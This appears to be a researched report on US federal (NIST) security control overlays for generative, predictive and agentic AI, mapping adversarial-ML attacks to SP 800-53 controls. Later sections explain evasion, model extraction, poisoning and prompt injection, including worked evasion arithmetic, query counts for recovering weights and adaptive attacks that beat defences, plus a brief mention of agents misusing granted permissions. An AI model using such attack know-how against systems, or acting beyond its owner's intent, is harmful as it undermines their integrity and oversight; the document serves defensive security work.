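# Security threats to generative, predictive and agentic AI systems, and what a US federal control overlay would need to cover

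## What is a federal security overlay, and what would one for AI protect?

A security control overlay is a set of safeguards that an organisation selects and adapts for a particular technology, mission or working environment. US federal agencies draw those safeguards from Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, maintains for all types of information systems. NIST has been preparing overlays for artificial intelligence (AI) since August 2025. It plans to cover five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. By early December 2026 it had published a concept paper and an annotated outline, but no draft overlay.

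NIST's premise is that AI systems are mostly software running on ordinary servers, networks and user accounts, so an agency that already protects those has done a good part of the work of securing AI. The controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software", according to the slides of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). Unlike ordinary software, though, AI systems include a model that learned its behaviour from data. Practitioners asked for the overlays. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that NIST's Katerina Megas said people at the agency's AI workshops valued its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, but also wanted implementation guidance at the level of security controls.

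### Controls, baselines and overlays

A control is a requirement for a safeguard, worded so that an assessor can check whether an organisation meets it. The catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), addresses threats that range from hostile attacks and foreign intelligence services to human error and natural disasters. Each control has a code and a name. AC-06, Least Privilege, is the sixth control in the Access Control family. It requires an organisation to give each user, and each program that runs on a user's behalf, only the access that the assigned work needs. A payroll clerk, for example, can open payroll records but cannot change the server's settings. A second number in brackets marks an enhancement, which is an addition to the basic control. SC-07 is Boundary Protection, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop data from leaving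 without permission. Some controls also have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses.

How many controls a system needs depends on the harm that a failure would do. FIPS 199, a federal standard of 2004, divides that harm among three security objectives:

- **Confidentiality** is protection against unauthorised disclosure. An assistant that answers staff questions from personnel files breaches it by telling one employee about another's medical leave.
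- **Integrity** is protection against improper change. Someone who slips false sensor readings into the records from which a maintenance model learns, so that the model later rates a failing pump as healthy, has attacked integrity.
- **Availability** is protection against loss of timely access. A flood of very long requests can tie up a language model until the staff who depend on it get no answers.

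For each objective, the agency judges how bad a loss would be. A limited effect counts as low impact, a serious one as moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one as high. The highest of the three judgements sets the level for the whole system. A chatbot that gives office hours might be low on all three. A model that ranks job applicants handles personal data and affects people's careers, so a moderate rating would be more plausible.

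A companion publication, SP 800-53B, contains a baseline, or starting set of controls, for each impact level. Baselines are generic, and agencies are supposed to tailor them. Tailoring can involve deciding where a control applies, substituting another that compensates for it, filling in values it leaves open, or adding instructions for implementing it, according to *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, a slide presentation by two NIST staff members (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025). An overlay packages such decisions for a whole class of systems, so that each agency does not have to make them alone. It can add controls to a baseline, change them or remove them, and any group with a shared interest may write one.

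NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists existing overlays for operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), national security systems, high-performance computing and high-value assets. Operational technology needs its own overlay because controls designed for office computers can be unsafe in a factory. An automatic screen lock, for example, protects a laptop but could keep an operator out of a control panel during an emergency. *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023), a guide for federal technologists, says that people who manage laboratory or factory systems probably need to apply an overlay, and advises them to check NIST's repository for ones that fit.

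The nearest thing to a finished example for AI is the annotated outline that NIST (2026) released in January, which includes a tailored AC-06 for predictive systems. NIST left the requirement unchanged and rewrote only the accompanying discussion, which now extends minimum access rights to models and their training pipelines as well as to users and services. NIST suggests that training pipelines, the services that run a model and the programs that monitor it should each have their own identity, and that service accounts should reach only specific datasets, computing resources and model artifacts (the files that make or define a model). A training pipeline has to write to the file of weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, while the service that answers requests only has to read it. With separate accounts, an intruder who takes over the answering service cannot use its permissions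 to rewrite the model.

### Four kinds of system

A predictive model takes in data about a case, such as sensor readings or a job application, and produces a label, a score or a forecast. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives recommendation services, résumé review and credit underwriting as examples. The model takes no further action, so any harm comes through a person or program relying on its output.

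Generative models have more open-ended inputs and outputs. A prompt can be almost any text, and in some systems images or sound, and the model produces new text, images, audio, video or code. Many organisations add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer from these passages, which the user did not write and may never see.

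An AI agent system typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools, according to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST wrote in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for example to search a mailbox. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. An agent's input therefore includes the results of its own actions as well as its instructions, and its output can include a changed file, a sent email or a new calendar entry.

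In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or delegate work to one another, and other software coordinates them. One agent's output becomes another's input, often without a person reading it.

NIST's use-case page instead describes agents by capacities such as understanding context, reasoning, planning and adapting. The October definition is more useful for choosing controls, because an agency can restrict a tool or an account but has no obvious way to apply least privilege to a capacity for planning.

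### The model, the information around it and the output

NIST's August 2025 concept paper lists three things to protect in each use case: the model and its artifacts, related information held in the infrastructure that runs the model, and the model's outputs (quoted in CDO Magazine's *NIST Developing AI Security Control Overlays to Address Emerging Risks*, 2025). NIST qualifies the list with "as appropriate", so the emphasis may vary by use case.

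All three are visible in one of NIST's own systems, a chatbot that its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence presented at the January 2026 workshop. The chatbot helps people, starting with the centre's own staff, navigate the centre's publications. When a user types a question, an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, helps find related passages in a database. Those passages go into the prompt of a language model, which must restrict its answer to them.

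The first things to protect are the two models and their artifacts. NIST's project page for its SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems gives training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples of the components the overlays will address. An attacker might copy these files or quietly alter them.

The related information would include the database of passages, the users' questions, the logs, and the passwords or keys that connect the parts. The source documents in this chatbot are public, so their secrecy hardly matters, but their integrity matters a great deal because anyone who altered a passage about password policy would change the advice that readers receive. An agency that loaded personnel files into the same design would have to protect both their secrecy and their integrity.

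The output is the answer the system gives, and it can mislead a reader or disclose something the reader has no right to know, even when nobody has tampered with a file. Security teams have the least experience protecting outputs, because conventional controls such as access rules and encryption do not test whether a sentence is true.

NIST does not intend the overlays to secure an entire organisation. *Managing Cybersecurity Risks in AI Use and Development* (2025), the National Council on Teacher Retirement's summary of NIST's concept paper, lists what NIST assumes is already in place: organisation-wide policies and procedures, limits on access to datasets and services, user account management, identity checks, configuration control and incident response. In its January outline, NIST went further and assumed a moderate-impact system whose owner had implemented the whole moderate baseline,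 though it promised to revisit this after receiving comments. By May, NIST's slides no longer named the moderate baseline. NIST still assumed an organisation-wide security programme, controls already selected and implemented, a process to assess and monitor them, and some familiarity with SP 800-53 and NIST's risk management process.

### The five use cases

In the generative use case, an organisation's staff use a language model to summarise documents or analyse data. Pillitteri and Vassilev divide this case by whether the organisation hosts the model on its own premises or a third party hosts it. Under either arrangement, RAG may draw on the organisation's own documents, the web, or both. The division of responsibility varies across these six combinations. An agency that hosts the model holds the weights and logs and must guard them. An agency that uses a vendor's model sends the vendor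 its prompts, including any internal passages that RAG has added, and depends on the vendor's security. When the sources include the web, outsiders can write some of the text that RAG gives the model.

For predictive AI the concept paper had four scenarios, which Abaya, writing for the technology company Pellera, sets out. Two used a third party's model, to automate a business process and to spot malicious activity. The other two used a model on the organisation's premises, for credit underwriting and for sorting résumés. In January NIST cut the four to two, each of which covers both kinds of hosting:

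- **Predictive maintenance.** A model analyses sensor or monitoring data, predicts which components will fail and automates the work orders for preventive repairs. The data belong to the organisation. It updates the model according to the maintenance that proved necessary.
- **Recruitment.** A model scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. Here the input comes from the public. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires.

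The main difference is who can supply the data. Anyone can send text to the recruitment model by submitting a résumé, but an attacker who wants to mislead the maintenance model must first gain access to a sensor or the system that stores its readings. Both models also learn from the consequences of earlier predictions, so a corrupted record can affect predictions long after it arrives. NIST therefore plans to cover the training, deployment and maintenance stages of the life cycle.

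The single-agent use case has two scenarios. An "enterprise copilot" connects to a worker's email, files, calendar and internal systems, and helps with tasks such as creating calendar events. A "coding assistant" works in an organisation's source code. According to NCTR's summary of the plan, the assistant can edit files, submit changes to the shared code, resolve conflicts between versions, write and run tests, browse internal and web resources, and help deploy the finished software. The second scenario deserves particular care because an assistant with all those permissions could read a page from the open web and, in the same session, change a program that other people will run.

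The example for multi-agent systems is expense reimbursement. According to Abaya, one set of steps extracts data from receipts and forms, a second checks each claim against company policy, often with RAG, and a third routes approved claims for payment. The process ends in a transfer of money, and the checking agent receives only what the extracting agent passes on.

For the fifth use case, which is for developers, NIST proposes to map SP 800-53 controls to two of its other documents instead of giving an office scenario. One is SP 800-218A, on secure software development for generative AI, which identifies the model artifacts that are critical to security. The other is a draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The use-case page marks the mapping as "resources pending".

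NIST expects organisations that run different types of AI to apply several overlays together. An agency with both a résumé model and a coding assistant, for example, would need more than one.

### Timetable and legal standing

NIST (2025) announced the concept paper on August 14, 2025. It then hoped to publish a first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025. What appeared instead, on January 8, 2026, was the annotated outline on predictive AI, a discussion draft for a workshop six days later. NIST took comments on it until February 13. The outline also contained a publication plan for a series of NIST Interagency Reports (IRs). The five use cases fit into four lettered volumes, because the two kinds of agent system share one. By May NIST had revised the titles:

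| Report | Title in May 2026 | Use case |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and Methodology | All five |
| IR 8605A | Controls for Securing Predictive AI Systems | Predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Controls for Securing Generative AI Systems | Generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for Developing Secure AI Systems | AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Controls for Securing Agentic AI Systems | Single agent; multi-agent |

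In January, NIST planned to release public drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on June 30. The other volumes were to follow through 2026 and 2027, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On May 5, NIST was still drafting the first two. The project page, last updated on October 20, has only the concept paper and the January outline. In early December it still listed no public draft of IR 8605 or any lettered volume, so NIST has missed both of its targets for a first draft.

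Agents come last in the planned order, although they have the widest power to act. NIST has already received more than 500 responses to its January 2026 request for information on agent security, which it says will inform the agent overlay.

NIST states that organisations "are not required to use the provided overlays" and describes them as a starting point from which users may take as much or as little as suits them. However, federal agencies must categorise their systems under FIPS 199 and start from an SP 800-53 baseline, except for national security systems. An AI overlay would add voluntary advice to that mandatory process, and an agency could make the advice binding on its own staff through internal policy.

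An executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On October 20, NIST therefore renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST did not revise earlier documents, so the concept paper and the outline keep the old terms. "Super intelligence" usually means a machine that surpasses people, but in the new titles it covers AI of any kind, including a model that sorts résumés. The abbreviation may also confuse readers of SP 800-53, where SI has long been the code for the System and Information Integrity family. For example, SI-04 is System Monitoring, which applies to mail servers as well as AI models.

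The overlays will rely on another NIST publication, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST used the 2025 edition for its outline. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks against agents, with comments open until December 18.

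## How are attacks on AI classified and matched to controls?

NIST builds each overlay by starting with a list of attacks and looking for SP 800-53 controls that would prevent, detect or limit them. The list comes from its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the edition NIST used for its January outline. It leaves ordinary cyberattacks to older taxonomies and excludes faults that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. The taxonomy therefore doesn't cover an intruder who copies a model's weights with a stolen administrator password, though the loss could be as serious as any from the attacks it covers.

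### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In NIST's recruitment use case, for example, an applicant might reword a résumé until the model scores it highly. The system is predictive, and the attack comes at the deployment stage, after training. The applicant wants a wrong answer, which violates integrity. The applicant needs to control only one input and doesn't need to know how the model works. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion. If the applicant instead inserted false hiring records into the training data, the attack would belong to the training stage and count as poisoning.

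For predictive systems, the taxonomy lists three attacker goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. These match the three security objectives of FIPS 199, except that "privacy" replaces "confidentiality". Privacy here covers the secrecy of the model as well as people's data, so working out a model's parameters by querying it is a privacy compromise even if no personal data leaks. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

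Attacker capabilities are the most useful part of the taxonomy for choosing controls, because an agency can take some of them away. An attacker on a predictive system may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. Another category, "label limit", covers attackers who can alter training examples but not their labels. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read. Access restrictions can keep outsiders away from training data and code. But a recruitment model has to accept résumés from the public, so its owner cannot take away attackers' control over inputs and must try to detect or limit the attacks that use it.

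An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from complete ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box"), where the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else. Researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system performs in the worst case, but black-box attacks are the most practical. A black-box attacker can also gain more knowledge over time. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction, learning a model's parameters or design from its answers, is often a step towards stronger attacks. Preventing extraction can therefore also hinder attacks that do not target confidential information.

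### The attack IDs

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each attack an ID, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.031 for model extraction. The first two digits roughly follow the attacker's goal: 01 is availability, 02 integrity, 03 privacy and 04 misuse. The exception is 05, supply chain attacks, which describes a route into the system rather than a goal. In a presentation on the edition, Vassilev said that the index allows fine-grained references to attacks and would help industry build products that check compliance.

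The numbering can mislead anyone who matches controls to it. Model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model itself, has three IDs: .011 when it harms availability, .026 when it harms integrity and .051 when the altered model comes from a supplier. Prompt injection has a single ID, .018, which appears under four goals. Two IDs for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection, .016 and .017, are in the body of the document by Vassilev and colleagues but missing from its index. The index also lists .037, "training data attacks", under privacy, but the passage with that number is about poisoning. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error on the page where the index begins and said it would make changes in a later revision. A compliance tool built from the index alone would have the same gaps.

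### What the November 2026 draft changes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the draft successor to the 2025 edition, still classifies attacks along the same lines but focuses on agents. Five of the 2025 edition's six authors wrote the draft, which is numbered NIST SP 2400-102e2026. The 2025 edition had less than a page specifically on the security of agents, and its index had no heading for them. To describe an attack on an email assistant, an assessor had to combine entries from the list of attacks on generative AI, such as indirect prompt injection (.015) and "compromising connected resources" (.039).

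According to NIST, the draft adds a separate index of attacks on agentic systems beside the general one to allow fine-grained references. This should help most with IR 8605D, the agent volume of the overlays, because its writers will be able to match a control to a specific attack on an agent. Every ID in the January outline comes from the 2025 edition, which NIST's project page lists as a basis for the overlays. If the final version changes any of those IDs, NIST will have to update the outline's references or publish a table that links old IDs to new ones.

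### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Two other classifications are widely used. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a knowledge base of attack techniques and cases. The cases include demonstrations by researchers and at least one poisoning incident on VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. ATLAS suits security teams that want to learn how an attack unfolded so they can rehearse or detect similar ones. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes "top 10" lists of risks for language model applications and for agents. The lists are short enough for developers to use as checklists.

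The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists are valuable but that "each covers only slices" of the threats. Cisco had a reason to stress the gaps because it was introducing its own framework, but the criticism is fair. The NIST taxonomy, for example, excludes ordinary cyberattacks. Organisations can also combine the lists. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and ATLAS. The NIST taxonomy has a practical advantage for an overlay because it pairs classes of attack with mitigations and discusses their limitations.

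### From an attack to a control

In August 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev presented the overlay method as four steps: identify a use case, assess its risks, identify and tailor controls, and find the gaps between those controls and the ones the organisation already has. In the January outline, NIST put the comparison with existing controls before the tailoring.

The use case determines who hosts the model, where its data come from and who can access it. NIST then assesses risk by considering threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact, and asks what is unique to the use case. For generative AI, Pillitteri and Vassilev listed 13 threats, the same 13 kinds of attack that appear in the generative part of the 2025 index. They gave no likelihoods or impacts, which would have to come from the scenario. For instance, indirect prompt injection is a more obvious danger to an assistant that reads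 the open web than to one that reads only documents written by its own agency.

To show how a threat leads to controls, they used model poisoning, which they defined broadly enough to include hidden backdoors, biases and degraded performance. They labelled the example "notional" and left the list of controls open-ended. Its 11 entries would work roughly as follows for an agency that downloads a model and adapts it on its own servers:

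- **Access and change.** AC-06 (Least Privilege) limits who can alter the weights. CM-02 (Baseline Configuration) records the approved version, and CM-03 (Configuration Change Control) requires a review before anyone replaces it.
- **Storage and separation.** SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest) protects the stored files. SC-32 (System Partitioning) can keep the training environment apart from other systems.
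- **Checks on files and data.** SI-07 (Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity) and its enhancement SI-07(01), Integrity Checks, reveal unauthorised changes. SI-03 (Malicious Code Protection) looks for harmful code, and SI-10 (Information Input Validation) can screen incoming training data.
- **Monitoring and suppliers.** SI-04 (System Monitoring) watches for suspicious activity. SR-03 (Supply Chain Controls and Processes) deals with weaknesses in how the agency obtains the model.

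All of the 11 controls except SC-32 are already in the moderate baseline of SP 800-53B. An agency that runs a moderate-impact system should therefore have the other ten in place before it installs any AI.

An overlay may still need to include controls that are already in the baseline. Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that organisations do not apply every control to every component, and they ask which AI-specific risks the existing controls address and which they miss. An agency might count SC-28 as satisfied because it encrypts its databases, yet keep model weights on an unencrypted research server. In practice, NIST keeps a baseline control in the overlay when people need to know how it applies to a model.

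The 11 controls work best against tampering that happens after the agency has received the model. If the supplier's copy already contains a backdoor, an integrity check will only confirm that the agency's copy matches it. SR-03 may lead the agency to choose a better supplier, but it cannot show that a given set of weights is clean. Vassilev and colleagues write that scanning model files helps with some supply chain risks, but that detecting a poisoned model requires new approaches. They also recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing the surrounding application to limit the damage from a bad output. This is probably more dependable than inspecting the weights, because it does not require the agency to find the backdoor.

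### The outline's 11 worked controls

NIST's January outline for predictive AI covers a different set of 11 controls, five of them in the moderate baseline, and cites attack IDs for each. In the table, a close fit means the control applies directly to the attacks NIST cites. A partial fit means the control helps with only some of those attacks, or NIST's new wording covers important attacks whose IDs it doesn't cite. A loose fit means the control and its new wording are mainly about something else.

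| Control | In moderate baseline | What the tailoring adds | Attacks cited | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Minimum access for "users, services, models, and pipelines" | Model poisoning (.011), data poisoning (.013) | Close |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Puts "AI components and dynamic models in scope" | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) | Partial |
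| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Small changes "could significantly alter model behavior" | Evasion (.022) | Loose |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Scans "after significant AI model or pipeline changes" | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) | Partial |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Automated methods "identify attempts to subvert the model" | Model extraction (.031) | Partial |
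| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Tracks weaknesses in "the model, data sets, and tools" | Data poisoning (.013), evasion (.022), supply chain attacks (.05, .051) | Close |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | "Benchmarks for resilience against known attack types" | Evasion (.022) | Partial |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Applies lessons from "existing predictive AI deployments" | Evasion (.022) | Partial |
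| SC-05(03), Denial-of-Service Detection and Monitoring | No | Watches for "activity outside of known parameters" | Model extraction (.031) | Loose |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Tests that "identify potential seeding by an attacker" | All privacy compromises (.03 to .034) | Partial |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Checks that "system level commands are not being submitted" | Model poisoning (.026) | Loose |

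The clearest mismatch is SC-05(03), which covers denial of service, an attack on availability. The only ID NIST cites for it is model extraction, a privacy compromise. A much better match in the predictive index is energy-latency attacks (.014), which are availability attacks that need only query access to the model. In its new wording for SC-05(03), NIST mentions corrupted data, uncontrolled queries and altered inputs, and warns of a "self-inflicted" denial of service from runaway retraining. None of these is extraction, but extracting a model may require a great many queries. Vassilev and colleagues list query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the defences, though they add that a determined and well-funded attacker can get around both. Monitoring for floods of requests could therefore expose some extraction attempts as a side benefit of the control.

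CM-04 requires an organisation to analyse the effects of a change before making it. An attacker attempting evasion changes the input without changing the configuration. Pairing CM-04 with evasion therefore makes sense only if a planned change, such as a new version of the model, would make evasion easier. The control's new wording is mostly about bias, drift and accuracy, which can become problems without an attacker.

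Under SI-03(08), NIST asks organisations to inspect incoming data for commands, as they would for SQL injection, an attack that hides database instructions in a form field. The stated purpose is to stop the release of information about the model. That would fit the privacy IDs, but NIST cites model poisoning instead. A successful command could conceivably alter the model's files, though the outline does not describe how.

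For SC-07(10), NIST cites the right harm, since every attack listed extracts information about a model or its training data. But boundary tools usually detect files or data leaving without permission, whereas these attackers infer information from answers that the system is supposed to give. NIST partly addresses this by asking for tests of what an attacker can extract. It supports this with a remark that attackers extract more when they start with more information, but the remark comes from the taxonomy's discussion of generative models. SI-19(06), Differential Privacy, fits two of the attacks better because it limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record. By definition, it mitigates reconstruction of training data and membership inference, which is finding out whether a record was in the training set. It does not protect the model from extraction. NIST includes SI-19(06)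 among 48 further candidates for the overlay but has not yet developed it.

The remaining partial fits mostly need more IDs. NIST says SI-04(02) should detect poisoning and evasion but cites only extraction. The quality metrics in SA-15(01) would also help reveal data poisoning that degrades the whole model, because such attacks usually cause a large drop in standard performance measures. Sharing knowledge of threats, under SA-15(08), is useful for evasion because an attack built on one model often works on another, but there is little reason to limit the control to evasion. Targeted poisoning, in which corrupted training examples change the model's answer in a few chosen cases, is harder to address with CM-02 and RA-05. An approved configuration may contain those examples, and a scanner for known software flaws will not recognise them.

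Across the 11 controls, NIST cites 10 of the 15 kinds of attack in the predictive index. The five missing are energy-latency attacks, black-box evasion, clean-label poisoning and the two forms of backdoor poisoning. NIST says that its list is incomplete and meant to illustrate the level of detail, so these gaps in a discussion draft could well disappear. For now, the IDs are best treated as pointers for further reading, not as evidence that a control stops the attack beside it.

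The controls outside the moderate baseline may cost agencies the most. Three of them, SA-11(02), SA-15(01) and SA-15(08), concern how developers test and improve a system. NIST assumes the same methods apply whether the agency, another group or an outside vendor builds the model. An agency that buys a finished model would probably need its contract to require threat modelling and metrics, because it cannot do the developer's work itself afterwards.

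### Will the controls for AI resemble those for other software?

NIST assumes that existing security controls will largely work for AI, and its drafts support this. In all 11 worked controls, NIST left the requirement unchanged and rewrote the discussion. It also filled in a value for one of them, RA-05, to specify when to scan. The 48 further candidates come from the existing catalogue too. Vassilev and colleagues observe that AI is software and inherits many of the weaknesses of the software supply chain. The measures they recommend against targeted poisoning include access controls on training data, which are already familiar in database administration.

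This evidence is somewhat circular. NIST set out to write overlays for SP 800-53, so it looked there for controls. A catalogue with broadly worded requirements can cover almost any new technology if the accompanying discussion is flexible enough. NIST seems aware of this, since it invited reviewers to propose controls that the catalogue lacks. A fairer test is whether a familiar control, once in place, gives the same assurance for a model as for other software.

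Conventional security controls mostly work for an AI system's files, accounts and servers. Encryption protects a file of weights as well as it protects a spreadsheet, and an account without permission to change either file cannot do so. Defences for the model's behaviour are less certain. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so most defences rest on experiments and may fail against a new attack. Training a model to resist evasion also usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas a patch for a web server does not normally make it worse at serving pages.

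Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the database its instructions and the user's data separately. Vassilev and colleagues see a similar flaw behind many attacks on language models, which receive instructions and data through one channel. Language models have no equivalent fix. SI-10, Information Input Validation, applies to both systems, and an assessor could mark the control as met for each, but it would protect the language model much less.

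In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. According to NIST, the proof supports moving to a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. This counts against testing a model once, approving it and leaving it alone. SP 800-53 already contains a control for continuous monitoring, CA-07, which NIST has proposed for the predictive overlay. The agency would need to monitor different things, such as changes in the model's answers, and respond to them more often.

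Incident response is also changing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants about the "unique challenges" of AI incidents, which include misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST now lists an update to SP 800-61, its general incident guidance, as future work. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA build on existing cybersecurity practice but say that incidents in the training and evaluation of agents raise "novel considerations", mainly because agents act on their own and have advanced hacking abilities.

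On balance, the premise is right about which controls an agency needs but overstates how much they will achieve. It probably holds best for predictive AI, the only type for which NIST has published worked controls. Unlike a predictive model, an agent can use a permission that its owner deliberately granted to do something the owner never wanted. Least privilege will not prevent this if the task requires that permission.

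## How can a predictive model be fooled, corrupted or made to leak?

An attacker can make a predictive model get a single case wrong, corrupt the records it learns from, or query it until its answers reveal something about those records or the model. In NIST's two predictive scenarios, outsiders write the résumés that the recruitment model reads, but they would have to break in to alter the maintenance model's sensor readings. Much of the research has used images, which resemble neither résumés nor sensor readings. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on models that work with tables of data and describes the research as "scattered".

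### Evasion

A linear model shows why small changes to an input can matter. It computes a score, w·x + b, by multiplying each feature in x by its weight in w, then adding the products and a constant b. Suppose the maintenance model orders a repair whenever the score is above zero, and an attacker who wants to hide a failing pump can change each reading by at most e. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker subtracts e from every reading with a positive weight and adds e to every reading with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by e times the absolute value of the weight, so the total drop is e times the sum of the absolute weights.

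With 100 features, weights of 0.1 and e = 0.05, each change lowers the score by 0.005, and all 100 together lower it by 0.5. A pump that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2 and gets no repair. A pump that scored 0.6 still gets a repair, because no combination of changes this small can bring its score below zero.

Most models are not linear, but a neural network behaves much like a linear model close to any one input. The gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, takes the place of the weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early attack on image classifiers, uses the gradient to change the input in a single step.

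An attacker who can only query the model must either work out its weights or attack without them. If the model returns its score, the attacker can work out the weights by changing one feature at a time. For the 100-feature linear model, this takes 101 queries, one on the original input and one for each feature. If the model returns only a decision, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the desired decision and move it step by step towards the input they actually want to submit, keeping that decision throughout. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A hiring portal that takes one application per person and replies weeks later allows far fewer, but an applicant might be able to practise on another copy of the same vendor's product.

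*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports query-only attacks on a CatBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees, that labels network connections as benign or malicious. The model used two numeric and two categorical features and was 99.3% accurate on 1,000 test records. A2PM, the strongest attack that produced validly formatted records, cut accuracy to 11.3%. When used to make malicious connections look benign, it succeeded for 84.5% of them.

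HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the model's answers, but mostly by producing impossible records. One field that can only be 0 or 1 reached 247,739. When Silva and colleagues made the attack respect the format, it changed 42.9%. A format check, which SI-10 (Information Input Validation) already calls for, would stop the unconstrained version without reducing accuracy, but would not stop A2PM. The rules did not cover relations between features, so even a valid record may describe a connection that could no longer do any harm.

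A model's measured robustness also depends on which attacks are counted. Silva and colleagues combined their measures into a robustness score out of 100. The model scored 65 when they averaged over the attacks suited to tabular data, and 13 when they counted only the most effective attack for each goal. An agency that sets benchmarks under SA-15(01), Quality Metrics, should ask for the second score, since a real attacker can choose the most effective attack.

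### Misleading a maintenance forecast

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports attacks on a model that predicts how many more operating cycles a jet engine will last. The tests used 10,196 windows of sensor readings from 100 engines in NASA's simulated turbofan data. The full system passes the forecast to a language model that issues work orders, but the sensor tests do not involve the language model.

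A pattern of small sensor changes, computed once and added to any engine's readings, moved the forecast by 65 cycles on average. It caused 70.2% of the healthy windows to trigger orders for immediate maintenance. Arunkumar and colleagues then compared defences against both this fixed pattern and an attacker who knew each defence and adjusted the changes to get past it. The last two columns of the table give the share of healthy windows that produced a false alarm.

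| Defence | Normal windows sent to a person | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | not applicable |
| Adversarial training | not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Escalation of uncertain forecasts | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Statistical anomaly detector | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct answers, to the training data. Here it reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the typical error from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles, but it lost most of its value once the attacker adapted. The anomaly detector had a perfect result against the fixed attack, but it also lost most of its value against the adapted one. A supplier who reports only the fixed test could therefore honestly claim that its detector stops every attack.

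The physics check relies on a fact about engines rather than a pattern in the data. Without a repair, an engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor compares each forecast with the last 30 it accepted for the same engine and alerts a person if the new one differs by more than a set margin. An attacker can still change the forecast, but only within that margin. This is the most convincing defence in the table, and it fits SI-10 better than a generic outlier test. However, an agency needs a comparable physical law for each kind of equipment and enough histories of healthy operation to set the margin.

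Even with the monitor in place, an attacker could hide trouble in 18.3% of the critical windows in data from an air-production unit on the Porto metro. An attacker seeking only disruption could trigger the monitor on 96.1% of queries and overwhelm maintenance planners with referrals. The monitor therefore protects integrity but gives attackers a way to harm availability.

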